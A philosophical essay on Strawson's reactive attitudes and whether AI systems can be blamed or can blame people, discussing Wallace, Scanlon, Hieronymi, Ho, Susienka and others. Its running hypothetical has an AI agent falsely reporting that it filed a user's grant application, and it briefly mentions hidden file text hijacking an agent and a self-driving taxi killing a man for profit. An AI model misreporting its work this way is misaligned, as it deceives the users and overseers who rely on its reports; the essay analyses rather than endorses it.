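# Reactive attitudes and whether AI can take part in moral accountability

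## Strawson's account of responsibility

Reactive attitudes, such as resentment, indignation, guilt and gratitude, are emotional responses to the good or ill will people show in their conduct. P. F. Strawson (1962) named them in *Freedom and Resentment* and argued that moral responsibility rests on them. On his account, people hold one another responsible by being prone to resent wrongs against themselves, to feel indignant at wrongs against others, and to feel guilty about their own wrongs. Much of the later philosophy of responsibility develops or criticises the essay. Strawson wrote only about human beings. AI systems now do some things that provoke these attitudes in people, such as making a commitment and failing to keep it, and some also judge what their users do. It is unclear whether any such system feels anything when it does so.

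Two invented cases help separate the questions this raises. In the grant case, a researcher asks an AI agent, a language model that can operate software on her behalf, to file her grant application. The agent promises to file it by Friday but never does, and on Friday evening it tells her that it has. She finds out a week later, when the funder's website shows no application under her name. In the data case, an AI research assistant is checking the statistics in a user's draft paper and finds that she invented the measurements for a third of her participants. It rebukes her, saying that she has done something wrong, that her co-authors deserve better, and that she should withdraw the draft. "Promise" and "rebuke" here describe what the two systems write, and it is disputed whether an AI can actually promise something or rebuke someone.

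In the grant case, the researcher holds the AI system accountable, so the researcher is the holder and the system is the target. In the data case, the system is the holder and the user is the target. Adults who can blame others can usually also take blame. Strawson did mention these as two capacities when he described young children as only on their way to holding the attitudes and to being objects of them. A machine might not acquire both capacities together, and it might acquire neither.

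### The quarrel over determinism

Strawson wrote about determinism, roughly the thesis that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, including human actions. Those he called pessimists hold that if determinism is true, nobody deserves blame or punishment. Those he called optimists hold that blame and punishment serve a purpose whether or not it is true, because they regulate behaviour in socially desirable ways. Strawson counted himself among those who do not know what the thesis of determinism is, and he set out to reconcile the two sides.

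Moritz Schlick's theory of moral pressure is a worked-out version of the optimists' position, and Bennett (2008), in *Accountability (II)*, contrasts it with Strawson's account. Suppose a man commits a murder because of a brain tumour, and will be mild and law-abiding once surgeons remove it. On Schlick's theory he is not accountable because threats would not have deterred him, so there is no use in applying moral pressure to him now. The same goes for babies and people under torture. Bennett grants that this draws the line in about the right place, but the theory leaves out the character of blame. A therapist can be perfectly cheerful while applying moral pressure, whereas blame involves something like hostility toward the person blamed.

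The theory would also settle the grant case easily. If a warning that false reports lead to shutdown gets the agent to report truthfully, then moral pressure works on it and it is accountable, whatever it meant, if anything, by the false report. Few people would accept that when the researcher asks whether the agent wronged her, she is asking only whether moral pressure works on it.

McGeer (2014) argues in *P. F. Strawson's Consequentialism* that the optimists' position is also incoherent. They agree that rational agents are the proper targets of praise and blame, but then recommend managing those agents with rewards and punishments, which disregards their status as rational agents. The pessimists notice this gap and try to fill it with a special freedom from causation, which Strawson dismissed as "panicky metaphysics". He proposed instead that ordinary human attitudes fill the gap, and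 that we can recognize this without settling whether determinism is true.

### One demand and three attitudes

Strawson starts from the commonplace that people care very much about what others intend toward them. If someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but only the contempt makes me resent him. Resentment is a response to the quality of his will, meaning the regard, disregard or malice toward others that his action expresses. It rests on a demand that people show one another a reasonable degree of goodwill, or at least no ill will or indifferent disregard.

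The demand takes three forms. When someone flouts it, a person who makes it on his own behalf feels resentment, and a person who makes it on behalf of others feels indignation. A person who accepts it as a claim on himself and fails to meet it feels guilt, or in milder cases compunction. The rebuke in the data case would fall under indignation, because the invented measurements harm the co-authors and the paper's readers, not the assistant.

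Strawson equated making a moral demand with being prone to reactive attitudes such as indignation: "The making of the demand is the proneness to such attitudes." If that sentence is literally true, an assistant that is not prone to indignation makes no moral demand on its user, whatever it writes to her. Rival theories of blame connect moral demands less closely to emotions, and the data case depends a good deal on whether those theories are right.

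Strawson also thought the three attitudes go together. He imagined a "moral solipsist", who resents injuries to himself and accepts others' claims on him, but feels nothing on behalf of third parties. Such a person would see himself as the only human being with a general claim to regard, and Strawson doubted that the case was conceivable. Anyone with one or two of the attitudes fully developed and no trace of the rest would be "a moral idiot or a saint". The Open University's *Strawson*, a study guide to the essay, points out that he calls the connection human and not merely logical, and that he traces it to a shared human nature and to life in human communities. That is a weak basis for predictions about software. A system with a counterpart of indignation but none of guilt would be strange by human standards, but the essay doesn't rule it out.

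### Excuses and exemptions

Strawson based his account of who is responsible on the pleas that people accept as reasons to drop their resentment. Some pleas are excuses, such as "He didn't know" and "He was pushed." The excused agent still owes others regard, but the excuse shows that he could have given it and still caused this injury. Other pleas are exemptions, which show that resentment toward the agent himself is inappropriate, because either the circumstances or the agent was abnormal. All of these pleas have counterparts in the grant case.

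| Plea | Strawson's examples | Counterpart in the grant case | What the researcher gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excuse | "He didn't know"; "He was pushed" | The funder's website displayed a false confirmation, and the agent passed it on | Her resentment over this one act |
| Temporary exemption | "He wasn't himself"; post-hypnotic suggestion | A stranger's hidden text in a file took over the agent's behaviour | Resentment toward the agent as it was on that day |
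| Standing exemption | "He's only a child"; compulsive behaviour | The agent is a language model, and language models cannot be party to the demand | All reactive attitudes toward it |

Anyone who offers the plea in the first row has already taken a position on the last row. A person who excuses the agent because the website misled it is treating the agent as something that could have shown the researcher disregard but did not. Someone who thinks no language model could ever show disregard has no reason to excuse the agent, just as nobody has reason to excuse a calculator.

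Strawson's account of what exempts someone from blame is thin, and Russell criticizes it in *Free Will and Moral Sentiments*. Strawson had argued that determinism could never exempt everybody, because abnormality cannot be the universal condition. Russell replies that this confuses abnormality with incapacity, since everyone could lack some capacity that fair blame requires even though not everyone can be abnormal. On this distinction, a language model is not exempt merely because it is abnormal by human standards. The case for exempting it has to name a capacity that it lacks.

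Russell lists the candidate requirements for responsibility that appear throughout Strawson's essay: a sense of reality, an ability to reason with others, conduct that makes sense in terms of conscious purposes, and a moral sense, by which Strawson meant susceptibility to attitudes such as guilt. Russell also describes a simpler alternative from R. Jay Wallace, who requires only the power to grasp and apply moral reasons and the power to regulate one's behaviour by them. The choice between the lists matters more for AI than for people, because a normal adult meets both, while an AI system might meet Wallace's without any capacity for guilt.

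### The participant and the objective attitude

When people drop the reactive attitudes toward someone altogether, they take up what Strawson called the objective attitude. They see him as a case for policy or treatment, to be "managed or handled or cured or trained". The objective attitude can include fear, pity and even some kinds of love, but it excludes resentment, gratitude and forgiveness. Those belong to the opposite attitude, the participant attitude, which treats someone as a party to a relationship. People who take the objective attitude toward someone can talk and negotiate with him, but they can only pretend to quarrel or reason with him.

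Strawson's list includes "trained," and training is literally how developers make and correct a language model. But Strawson insisted that people can take the objective attitude toward normal adults too, as a refuge from the strains of involvement, as an aid to policy, or out of curiosity. His text therefore does not support concluding that AI systems belong on the objective side by construction. Taking the objective attitude toward something does not settle what else it is fit for. Bennett takes the core of the attitude to be an inquiry into how something is structured or how it functions. On that definition, a neurologist adopts it toward every patient, including patients who could insult her and deserve her resentment.

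Children are Strawson's example of a mixed case. Parents both train and reproach a child, and they gradually shift toward treating the child as a full participant in moral relationships. Strawson writes that "rehearsals insensibly modulate towards true performances". Someone might scold the grant agent as a similar kind of rehearsal. But parents know roughly how a child will develop, because nearly all children become responsible adults, and nobody has comparable knowledge about language models.

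McGeer's reading makes blaming more like training, but still distinct from it. She thinks Strawson kept the optimists' interest in consequences in a better form, though she admits that most interpreters think he rejected it. On her account, someone who resents what a person did is also telling him that he can do better and asking for a reply. She calls responsible agents co-reactive, meaning that they respond to other people's reactive attitudes with attitudes of their own, by justifying themselves, arguing back, apologising or changing their ways. Even a defensive, indignant reply counts, because it shows some understanding that a norm applies. These exchanges develop the moral capacities they require.

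On McGeer's view, blame changes behaviour through the target's understanding of a demand. If the researcher writes the agent an angry message, it might apologise and check every submission from then on. Its later conduct could be identical if its developer instead retrained it on ten thousand examples of honest reporting. Only the first change could count as co-reactivity, and whether it does depends on what caused the apology.

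### Holding responsible and being responsible

Strawson is famous for reversing the common-sense order in which we first find out whether someone is responsible and then blame them if they are. He held that the whole framework of reactive attitudes comes with human society and "neither calls for, nor permits, an external 'rational' justification". People can criticise and revise particular attitudes from within the framework, just as they can correct a particular inference without first justifying inductive reasoning.

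Interpreters still disagree about how he argued for this. According to Hieronymi (2020), in *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*, some think he relied on a psychological claim, that people are unable to give the attitudes up, and others think he relied on a conceptual one, that nobody can call a whole practice into question using notions which that practice constitutes. Hieronymi thinks neither reading can be complete, since Strawson twice accuses his opponent of a kind of contradiction, and she bases the argument on an underlying picture of moral demands and relationships. Emilsson (2024), in *Minimal Optimism*, examines both her reconstruction and the reversal, and concludes that neither shows that determinism is irrelevant to responsibility. Russell makes a simpler objection, that humans' natural liability to resentment may need no justification, but it does not show that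 any particular instance of resentment is justified.

Russell's objection applies fully to AI. People may well be naturally inclined to get angry at a talking machine that lies to them, but the researcher's anger at the grant agent may still be a mistake. Strawson's appeal to deep roots does little to justify her anger, because it applies only to relationships that people could not live without, and people can still live without blaming software.

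There are at least three ways to understand the relation between holding someone responsible and their being responsible, and each raises a different question about whether AI can take part in moral accountability.

Taken most literally, the reversal means that blaming people makes them responsible. De Mesel and Heyndels, in *The Facts and Practices of Moral Responsibility*, call this an obtainment thesis and reject it. If it were true, the severely mentally ill would become responsible as soon as others began to blame them, and no one could blame another person by mistake. In the grant case, the agent would become responsible once people were disposed to resent it, and would stop being responsible once they lost that disposition. We could then settle whether AI systems are responsible by surveying people's attitudes, which seems reason enough to reject the thesis.

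A second reading replaces actual attitudes with fitting ones. An attitude is fitting when its object really has the features that the attitude presents it as having, as fear is fitting where there is danger. An attitude can be useful without being fitting. An angry complaint might get the developer to repair the grant agent even if there was nothing in the agent to be angry at. Cuypers gives the usual formula, that a person is responsible for an action exactly when resentment, gratitude or some other reactive attitude would be an appropriate response to it, and that this appropriateness makes the person responsible. The question about the grant agent is then whether its false report really expressed disregard for the researcher, and she and everyone else could be wrong about that.

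De Mesel and Heyndels develop this reading in a way that keeps a role for practice. On their criterion thesis, human practices determine what counts as being responsible, and the facts determine whether a given agent meets that standard. They use tables as an analogy. Calling chairs "tables" does not turn them into tables, but if everyone did it for long enough, the word would take on a new meaning, table*, which covers both. Likewise, if people systematically blamed the mentally ill, the mentally ill would be responsible* but not responsible in the present sense. If people a generation from now routinely blamed software that lacked everything people now look for in a responsible agent, that software would be responsible*. This would not be a discovery that AI systems were responsible after all, because the meaning of "responsible" would have changed.

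The third view gives up the reversal and treats responsibility as an independent fact that the attitudes at most detect. Cuypers describes a "ledger" version, on which being responsible for an act consists in the act's belonging to one's moral record, regardless of what response would be appropriate. De Mesel, in *Being and Holding Responsible* (2021), lists several philosophers who make holding responsible depend on being responsible, including Fischer and Ravizza, and Brink and Nelkin. On this view, people developed resentment as a way of reading other people, and it might mislead them about software in either direction. The view is also favorable to the assistant in the data case, because a holder without indignation would lack one way to detect the user's guilt but could still learn of it from the spreadsheet.

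Strawson's later remarks suggest that the last two views are closer than they look. De Mesel (2022), in *Taking the Straight Path*, cites a 1995 reply in which Strawson conceded that one of his arguments about determinism either failed or begged the question. Strawson then listed conditions of responsible action without mentioning the reactive attitudes: the agent was under no overwhelming compulsion, had the resources and opportunity to do otherwise, knew what he was doing, was aware of other possibilities, and chose in light of his beliefs, attitudes and preferences. De Mesel reads this as consistent with Strawson's earlier view. On his reading, the list explains how the concept of responsibility operates, while the reactive attitudes explain why human beings have the concept and why it has these conditions rather than others. Each condition bears on whether an action could show good or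 ill will.

That seems to me the most defensible version of the account, and it makes the grant case tractable. We can go down the list and ask whether the agent knew it had not filed the form, whether it recognized that it could admit this, and whether it has anything that deserves to be called an attitude or a preference, which will be the hardest question to answer.

### Three senses of responsibility

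Philosophers since Strawson have distinguished three senses of "responsible". Attributability is the least demanding: an act is attributable to an agent when it reflects the agent's character. If the grant agent consistently reports success to users when a task has gone badly, its false report comes from a settled disposition, and the researcher can attribute the report to the agent as she would attribute a lie to a liar. Answerability requires that others can ask the agent for its reasons. The researcher might ask why the agent told her that the form had been submitted, and the agent would be answerable if it could give its actual reason, for instance that it had ranked a reassuring reply above an accurate one.

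Accountability means that others can fittingly blame the agent, so the agent is accountable for the false report if the researcher's resentment is fitting. This is close to Bennett's usage, in which someone is accountable for an action when praise or blame for it would not be inappropriate. Strawson's attitudes also belong to this sense of responsibility, which does not follow from the other two senses. A four-year-old who grabs a toy out of greed, and says so when asked, has acted in character and given the true reason, but sensible parents still hold back most of their resentment. Similarly, an AI agent with a stable character and an accurate account of its own reasons could be exempt from blame for a lie, even though the lie was its own.

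## Whether a system without resentment can hold people accountable

Suppose that the assistant in the data case, which rebuked its user for inventing measurements, feels nothing, not even indignation on behalf of the co-authors. What it wrote can still be true. But it may only have described her conduct without blaming her, and even if it did blame her, it may have had no right to.

On Strawson's view, an assistant without resentment could not hold people accountable. Later philosophers have offered several other accounts of blame, which disagree about what someone must feel to hold another person accountable.

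### What blaming is

R. Jay Wallace stays closest to Strawson. In *The Politics of Grievance and Other Pathologies of Influence* (2024), he restates a view he has held since the 1990s. On this view, holding people accountable means taking a stance in which one is disposed to react with resentment, indignation or guilt when they violate moral expectations, and blaming them means actually having one of these attitudes because of what they did. He describes all three attitudes as forms of angry disapproval.

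On this definition, the assistant has not blamed the user. Whether it has held her accountable depends on how Wallace's account is worded. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) reports that, in his original account, people hold someone responsible if they either feel one of the attitudes or judge that feeling it would be appropriate. A parent who is too tired to get angry but knows that anger would be justified meets the second condition. An assistant that judges indignation appropriate but feels none seems to meet it too. The parent could get angry on another day and the assistant never could, but that difference matters only under the 2024 wording, which requires a disposition to react.

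George Sher argues against emotional theories of blame by pointing out that people can blame Nero for the burning of Rome without feeling resentment or indignation toward him. Defenders can reply that people today only judge Nero blameworthy and don't actually blame him, or that someone can be in an emotional state without feeling it. The second reply concedes a lot in the case of software, because it allows for anger that nobody feels.

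Hieronymi (2004), in *The Force and Fairness of Blame*, doubts that feeling could give blame its force. If blame were only an unpleasant disturbance in someone else, it would be hard to see why it matters so much to the person blamed. She thinks most of its force comes from the judgment that the person failed to show proper regard for others. She compares blame to distrust, which is a burden mainly because it is bad to be untrustworthy and for others to know it. Michael Zimmerman also treats blame as a judgment, but for him the judgment is that there is a debit in the person's moral ledger.

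If blame is a judgment, the assistant needs only to be able to judge. It would have to conclude that she knew the numbers were false and disregarded the people who would rely on them. Concluding that the numbers are false is not enough, because a typing error also produces false numbers. Hieronymi points out that someone can act as if they blame a person without actually blaming them, which makes their words an insincere expression of blame. If the assistant rebuked her without having reached any such conclusion, its rebuke would be insincere in the same way.

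The usual objection to judgment theories of blame is that someone can judge that an act was wrong without blaming the person who did it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a criminal's partner who sees that the crime was wrong but admires the criminal's skill in carrying it out. Gary Watson complained that such theories turn people who blame into "moral clerks" who record faults from a detached standpoint. An AI assistant that pointed out invented measurements and misplaced decimal points in the same even tone would fit his description.

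Brink and Nelkin, in *The Nature and Significance of Blame*, try to keep the judgment and answer this objection. They think the core of every case of blame is an aversive attitude toward someone, based on the belief that she is blameworthy. The attitude can be as mild as a reader's dismay at Agamemnon for sacrificing his daughter, but it cannot be indifference, so an assistant that feels nothing would lack it. They also suggest another version, in which the core is a stance of holding something against someone that consists partly of dispositions. They compare this to loving baseball, which is partly a matter of watching games, making time for them and caring who wins. An assistant might have many of the dispositions that go with holding the fabrication against the user, such as seeking an explanation and pressing her to make amends, but it is less clear whether it could have enough of them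 without any that involve feeling.

For T. M. Scanlon, to blame someone is to judge that her conduct impairs her relations with others, and to revise one's own attitudes and intentions toward her because of it. Chislenko recounts Scanlon's example of a friend, Joe, who makes cruel jokes about him at a party. Scanlon might stop confiding in Joe, or decide to demand an apology. The assistant could similarly ask for raw instrument files before it analyses anything else the user uploads. But if it keeps no memory of her after the conversation ends, it cannot change how it deals with her later.

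Critics object that Scanlon's conditions fit too few cases of blame and miss something in the rest. Susan Wolf describes a hot-headed but loving family whose members blame one another without regarding their relationships as impaired. Sher asks how the theory covers car thieves, who usually have no relationship with their victims. Scanlon answers that all rational agents stand in a moral relationship, but it is an open question whether the assistant is a rational agent in his sense. Wallace complains that the theory "leaves the blame out of blame", and this complaint is more persuasive when the one doing the blaming has no feelings. A bank that lowers the credit limit of a customer who lied on a form has judged her conduct and revised its dealings with her, but few people would say that the bank's software blames her.

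Angela Smith adds protest to Scanlon's account. She thinks people blame someone when they revise their attitudes and intentions to protest what that person did, and that this requires no particular emotion. Matthew Talbert also treats blame as protest, but he gives that role to resentment and similar attitudes, which the assistant lacks. On Smith's version, the rebuke looks like a good candidate for protest, since "your co-authors deserve better" is the kind of thing a protester says on someone's behalf. But displaying those words isn't enough, since a placard can display them too and only the person holding it protests. The assistant would also have to oppose the treatment of the co-authors in some sense that goes beyond displaying a sentence about it.

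Unspoken blame is a problem for protest theories. Brink and Nelkin observe that people can discover they have blamed their parents for years, whereas it would be odd to discover that one had been promising them something. Blaming, unlike promising, is apparently not something people do with words. If they are right, a person's blame exists before she speaks, and a transcript of an AI assistant's rebuke could not by itself show that the assistant blamed anyone.

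Shoemaker and Vargas (2019), in *Moral torch fishing*, define blame by its function, which is to signal that the blamer is committed to a set of norms and to enforcing them. This looks like the easiest theory for a machine to satisfy, because it doesn't require any feeling. Brink and Nelkin argue against any theory that defines blame by what it achieves. If researchers found that blame is a poor way to bring about remorse or better behaviour, and that gentler methods work better, nobody would conclude that people had never really been blaming each other. Silent blame is also awkward for a signalling theory, since it reaches no one.

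The theory does require the assistant to have a commitment for its rebuke to signal. If the user asks it ten minutes later to smooth the invented measurements so that no reviewer will notice them, and it does, then its rebuke was a false signal, however well worded. The rebuke's credibility also depends on what the sender risks by making it. *Moral Diversity and Moral Responsibility* argues that expressions of the reactive attitudes are often what economists call cheap talk, and that they work as costly signals when people praise and blame across moral differences. A colleague who confronts the user risks a friendship and perhaps a collaboration. The assistant risks nothing obvious, though the company that built it risks losing a subscriber. If the rebuke is credible as a signal at all, it may be better evidence of the company's commitments than of the assistant's.

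It may be a mistake to look for one definition of blame. Fricker (2016), in *What's the Point of Blame*, notes that some blame is little more than dispassionate judgment. She takes the central case to be communicative blame, in which the blamer tries to get another person to see a wrong as the blamer does. Wallace also now accepts that there are kinds of blame besides the angry kind he studies. He can therefore deny that the assistant blames the user in his sense and still grant that it blames her in a less demanding sense.

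The thinner kind would lack some of what Wallace values in angry blame. He thinks anger shows that a relationship still matters to the angry person, and that it can lead to acknowledgment, apology and amends. Here the user has no reason to apologise to the assistant. Any amends she makes must be to her co-authors, who don't yet know what happened.

### Standing

Even when someone deserves blame, a particular critic may not be entitled to blame them. Philosophers call the entitlement to blame a particular person for a particular wrong "standing", and they usually name three things that undermine it: the critic is a hypocrite who has done the same thing, she is complicit in the wrong, or the matter is none of her business.

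Philosophers disagree about why hypocrisy matters, and their explanations have different implications for a machine. Wallace argues that everyone has an interest in avoiding disapproval, and that the hypocrite gives her own interest more weight than her target's. An assistant with no interest in avoiding disapproval cannot favour itself in this way. Patrick Todd argues that the hypocrite isn't committed to the norm she invokes, which could be true of an assistant. Suppose the same language model runs both the data assistant and the grant agent, which lied to its own user about an application. A person does not lose standing because her sister lies, but two copies of one model have much more in common than sisters do. The lie in the grant case would therefore be some evidence that the model in the data case is not committed to honesty either.

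Complicity is simpler. G. A. Cohen's list of replies to a complicit critic includes "you gave me the means to do it". The user could say this to the assistant if, a week earlier, she had asked it for realistic example data and it had produced the numbers without asking what they were for.

In *Moral Difference between Humans and Robots*, Ho argues that robots that behave morally but have no emotions and are not persons always fail the condition that blamers mind their own business. He accepts Scanlon's view that blame responds to an impaired relationship, and he holds that such robots have no interpersonal relationships to impair. For example, a passer-by may reproach a couple for arguing loudly in a shopping mall, because the couple are showing disrespect to the people around them. A robot on an errand for its owner receives no such disrespect, so it would be meddling if it reproached them.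 Ho treats this as one reason against having robots blame people, but he accepts that other reasons can outweigh it.

That argument fits the data case badly, because the user asked the assistant to check her statistics. An accountant hired to check a firm's books is not meddling when he says that the treasurer has been stealing, even if none of the money was his. Ho could answer that the accountant is a person, but then the objection is that the assistant isn't one, and the charge of meddling adds nothing. Brink and Nelkin suggest that any member of the moral community may have some standing to blame a moral wrong unless something like hypocrisy or complicity defeats that standing. On that approach, the dispute is about whether the assistant is a member.

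Reis-Dennis (2025), in *Blame's Topography*, thinks that standing to blame depends on the blaming attitude. He describes a newly married couple who have divided up their thank-you notes. The husband puts his off for months, and when he finally starts, he learns that his wife hasn't started hers. He cannot fittingly feel righteous indignation, which looks down on its target, because he is no better than she is. He also cannot fittingly resent her, because resentment presents the wrongdoer as having raised herself above her victim, and the two are level. But he can still judge that they both acted badly and stop relying on her to take the lead in household tasks.

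If Reis-Dennis is right, an assistant without feelings has less standing to lose than a person has. A person's faults can make their indignation or resentment unfitting, but the assistant feels neither, and its judgment that the user acted badly would still stand despite its own faults. A rebuke worded as outrage could still cause trouble, because it implies that the speaker is in a position to look down on the user, and an assistant known to have lied is not in that position.

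The experiments in *On the Perception of Moral Standing to Blame* suggest that a critic's perceived moral commitment is a key reason people grant them standing. Critics who had done wrong recovered a little standing by admitting it and expressing guilt. Users may therefore judge an assistant's standing by how morally committed it appears, regardless of what, if anything, it feels.

### The reciprocity claim

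Some philosophers would deny the assistant standing for a more basic reason, that it cannot receive blame. Madva (2019), in *Equal Rights for Zombies?*, puts this in terms of philosophical zombies, imagined beings that function exactly as humans do but have no felt experience. He is arguing against Neil Levy, who thinks felt experience is irrelevant to responsibility. Madva concedes that a zombie's verdicts about who deserves blame would be just as reliable as ours. He still finds it "particularly repugnant" to think that zombies could properly dish out blame if they cannot take it. Applied to the assistant, the argument runs as follows:

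1. To hold someone accountable is to take part in a practice of giving and receiving blame.
2. Only those who can receive blame may legitimately give it.
3. To receive blame, one must be able to feel something in response, such as guilt or hurt.
4. The assistant cannot feel anything.
5. Therefore the assistant cannot legitimately hold the user accountable.

We assume here that the system has no feelings. Whether a target of blame has to feel anything is a large, separate question. The remaining claims are about who may blame others and what it is to hold someone accountable.

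When people complain that someone criticizes others but can't accept criticism, they normally mean someone who would be hurt by it and has arranged to avoid it, like a manager who mocks his staff and sulks when they answer back. He claims a protection that he denies to others. A system that criticism cannot hurt isn't protecting itself from anything, so the complaint gives only weak support to the claim that the assistant is not entitled to blame people. Madva himself admits that disputes of this kind tend to end in appeals to intuition.

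Children also pose a problem for the claim. A six-year-old can properly tell her father that he broke his promise, although when she breaks hers, adults hold back most of the blame they would direct at one another. Madva could reply that a reproach can at least hurt her, and that she is developing the other capacities needed to take blame. This reply defends a weaker version of the claim, on which someone who holds others accountable must be able to take some blame but not necessarily as much as she gives.

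Wallace's recent work suggests a better argument for reciprocity, though he doesn't apply it to machines. He treats angry blame as a form of social power, because people are susceptible to one another's attitudes. This power is easily abused, as when a boss throws plates at the wall so that his staff will defer to him. Equals hold it over each other, so anyone who blames unfairly can expect blame in return. Suppose the assistant was wrong, and the measurements looked invented only because a file conversion had stripped out their timestamps. The user can tell it that it accused her unjustly, and it will probably apologise. The matter is then over for the assistant, but she has spent an evening thinking her career was finished. This is a good reason to want someone to answer for the assistant's accusations. But a developer who corrects the fault, or a person who hears her complaint, could do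 that without the assistant feeling anything.

### Judges, referees and speed cameras

Judges and referees hold people accountable as part of their jobs, which casts doubt on the claim that holding people accountable means taking part in an exchange of blame. Most people would prefer that a judge not be angry with the forger she sentences. A referee who sends off a player needs to have seen the foul and to know the rule, and if the referee is also furious, that is a reason to worry about the decision.

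These examples show that someone can hold a person accountable without feeling anything at the time. They don't refute Madva, who requires only the capacity for such feelings. The judge and the referee can both feel guilt and resentment, and other people can blame them for bad decisions. A speed camera has no such capacity. It photographs a car and a computer prints a fine, possibly without anyone feeling anything about it at any stage. The driver still has to answer for speeding, but it is natural to say that the traffic authority held her accountable by using the camera.

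The authority is a better test than the camera because it does hold people accountable and, as a body, feels nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a relevant debate about criminal courts. Watson and Gustavo Beade worry that a state may be partly responsible for the disadvantages that lead people into crime, and that this complicity undermines its standing to blame them. Nicola Lacey and Hanna Pickard reply that criminal law differs sharply from personal relationships, and that a public institution can keep its authority to hold people accountable after losing its standing to blame. If they are right, some accountability rests on authority and does not need reciprocal blame. R. A. Duff, by contrast, connects the legitimacy of a criminal trial with moral standing and ties blame to communities whose members are accountable to one another.

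An AI system might therefore do any of three things when it confronts someone about a wrong, and different objections apply to each.

| What the assistant does | What it might write to the user | Who holds her accountable | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blames in its own name | "You should be ashamed of this, and I won't trust your data again" | The assistant | Its own hypocrisy or complicity, or an inability to blame at all |
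| Passes on another person's blame | "Your co-author has asked me to tell you how angry he is" | The co-author | The co-author's own hypocrisy or complicity, or his never having sent the message |
| Applies a rule | "University policy classes this as fabrication, so I have referred the file to the integrity office" | The university | An unjust rule, a mistaken finding, or no way to appeal |

The assistant needs to be capable of blame only when it blames someone in its own name. When it passes on a message or applies a rule, its lack of feeling matters about as much as the camera's does, provided a person or institution really is behind the message or rule.

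In the data case as first described, the co-authors haven't found out, so they have no blame for the assistant to pass on, and no university has asked it to police anything. Its rebuke is either blame in its own name or something less than blame. One way to decide is to ask whether the rebuke gave the user a new reason to act. Ori Herstein's account of standing starts from the idea that a wrongdoer already has reasons to stop, admit what she did and apologise, and that someone who blames her adds a further reason by directing her to do so. The user already had strong reasons to withdraw the draft. If the assistant adds no further reason by telling her to withdraw it, it has given her good advice and an accurate account of the blame that other people could justly direct at her. This is still worth having, and it seems to be the most that an assistant without feelings or delegated authority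 can safely claim to offer.

Ho considers the suggestion that robots can act as surrogates, conveying the goodwill of the people who deploy them. He agrees that they can, but denies that this is as good as receiving goodwill directly. If a father buys an excellent care robot to bring up his daughter, she may reasonably conclude that he does not love her enough to do it himself. Similarly, if a co-author has software deliver his reproach, the user may think he didn't consider her worth a conversation.

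### Whether people are owed human judgment

Ho's example of the father suggests that people sometimes have a claim to another person's involvement, and not only to the right result. In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (*Philosophy of AI*, 2026), Susienka argues that judges and doctors who hand life-altering decisions over to AI fail the people concerned, even if the AI reaches the same conclusions human experts would have reached. A defendant facing life in prison deserves a decision from someone who appreciates what the sentence will mean for him and endorses it as her own. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight. Without it, she thinks, he does not receive what Stephen Darwall calls recognition respect, the respect people are due simply as moral agents. She also thinks that people who hand over such decisions gradually lose the habit of taking responsibility for their society. She concludes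 that people have a right to have a human make some very high-stakes decisions, and that the public should deliberate about which decisions those are.

Susienka answers several objections. One is that an AI judge might treat every defendant alike, which seems to respect them as equals. She replies that equal treatment is not the same as recognition by another person who sees how vulnerable the defendant is. Another is that AI systems are becoming more capable agents. She grants that they pursue goals and respond to their surroundings, but denies that they can take moral responsibility. Even if they could, she doubts that people should hand over duties that arise from their relationships with one another. A third is that a human judge could review and sign whatever the AI recommends. In response, she draws on Karen Yeung's warning, in a Council of Europe report, that human supervisors may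 be reluctant to intervene and may end up taking the blame for systems they only partly control.

Her position has exceptions. She accepts that people who have suffered from biased courts may prefer an AI judge, and she would not necessarily stop them from having one. She also accepts that an AI decision may sometimes be the best option available.

Many human officials also fail to meet the demand that someone bear the weight of a decision. A magistrate who hears forty cases in a morning is unlikely to dwell on what each sentence will mean. Susienka could say that this magistrate fails the defendants too, and she does say that life-changing decisions should move the people who make them. But then a defendant choosing between a hurried magistrate and a careful machine gets recognition from neither, and he may sensibly choose whichever is more accurate.

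She also objects that AI judges people by statistics about others who resemble them, such as people with the same postcode. This is true of fewer systems than she suggests. It is a fair description of COMPAS, a program that courts in the United States have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. But the data assistant read this user's own spreadsheet and found a problem in it. Its rebuke may be wrong in other ways, but it was not based on statistics about people like the user.

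Ho reaches a similar conclusion by considering paternalism, which means interfering with someone against his will for his own good. He imagines that Tom, who is seriously ill and in great pain, has decided to kill himself. In one version a robot stops him, and in another a passer-by called Rachel does. Ho supposes that both interventions are justified but thinks Rachel's is less awful. She acts out of care for Tom, and she has a will that he can resent afterwards. She might tell him that she meant no disrespect, and he might forgive her. The robot has no will, so any resentment he feels toward it is pointless. Ho infers that people have a reason to intervene in one another's lives that robots lack, because people are by default participants in relationships with one another.

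The same contrast applies to rebukes. If a colleague had confronted the user, the user could have lost her temper, defended herself, and later apologised for both the data and the shouting, and the two might have gone on working together. If the assistant rebukes her, she has nobody to do this with. That is a real loss, but its size depends on Ho's assumption that the machine has no emotions and is not a person. He says that his argument does not apply to robots that are persons.

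He also considers the objection that people form relationships with robots, much as they do with pets. He replies that dogs have emotions, and that a relationship with a robot exists only if a person has chosen to have one. He compares this to adoption, where parent and child have reasons to look after each other only once the parent has adopted. His reply allows for a relationship with the assistant. A researcher who has worked with it every day for a year and told it to be blunt about her mistakes has made the kind of choice Ho describes, so she can't easily object that her mistakes are none of its business.

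People also do not always want a human judge at the first stage. Someone who has invented data may find it easier to hear about it from a system that cannot despise her, while there is still time to withdraw the draft. Susienka's argument applies much more strongly if the university later has to decide whether she keeps her job. The university could use software to find the invented numbers and still require a person to hear her explanation, make the decision and tell her.

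## Whether an AI system can show good or ill will

The researcher's resentment in the grant case is fitting only if the agent's false report expressed ill will or disregard toward her. If an AI system's actions cannot express either, she is mistaken about what kind of thing the agent is.

Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) give the most direct argument that an AI system's conduct can express a bad will, in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*. They compare two taxi drivers. Travis cares only about profit. One night he sees a man lying in a narrow lane. He can't steer around him, turning back would take time, and nobody is watching, so Travis runs him over. Tesber is a self-driving taxi whose main goal is also profit, and it has learned that breaking traffic rules is profitable when nobody is watching. In the same situation, it infers that running the man over is the most efficient option,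 and does it. If Travis is blameworthy because he is indifferent to the man, Tesber seems to be blameworthy too. An obvious objection is that Tesber is only metaphorically indifferent, and the rest of their argument aims to show that it is literally indifferent.

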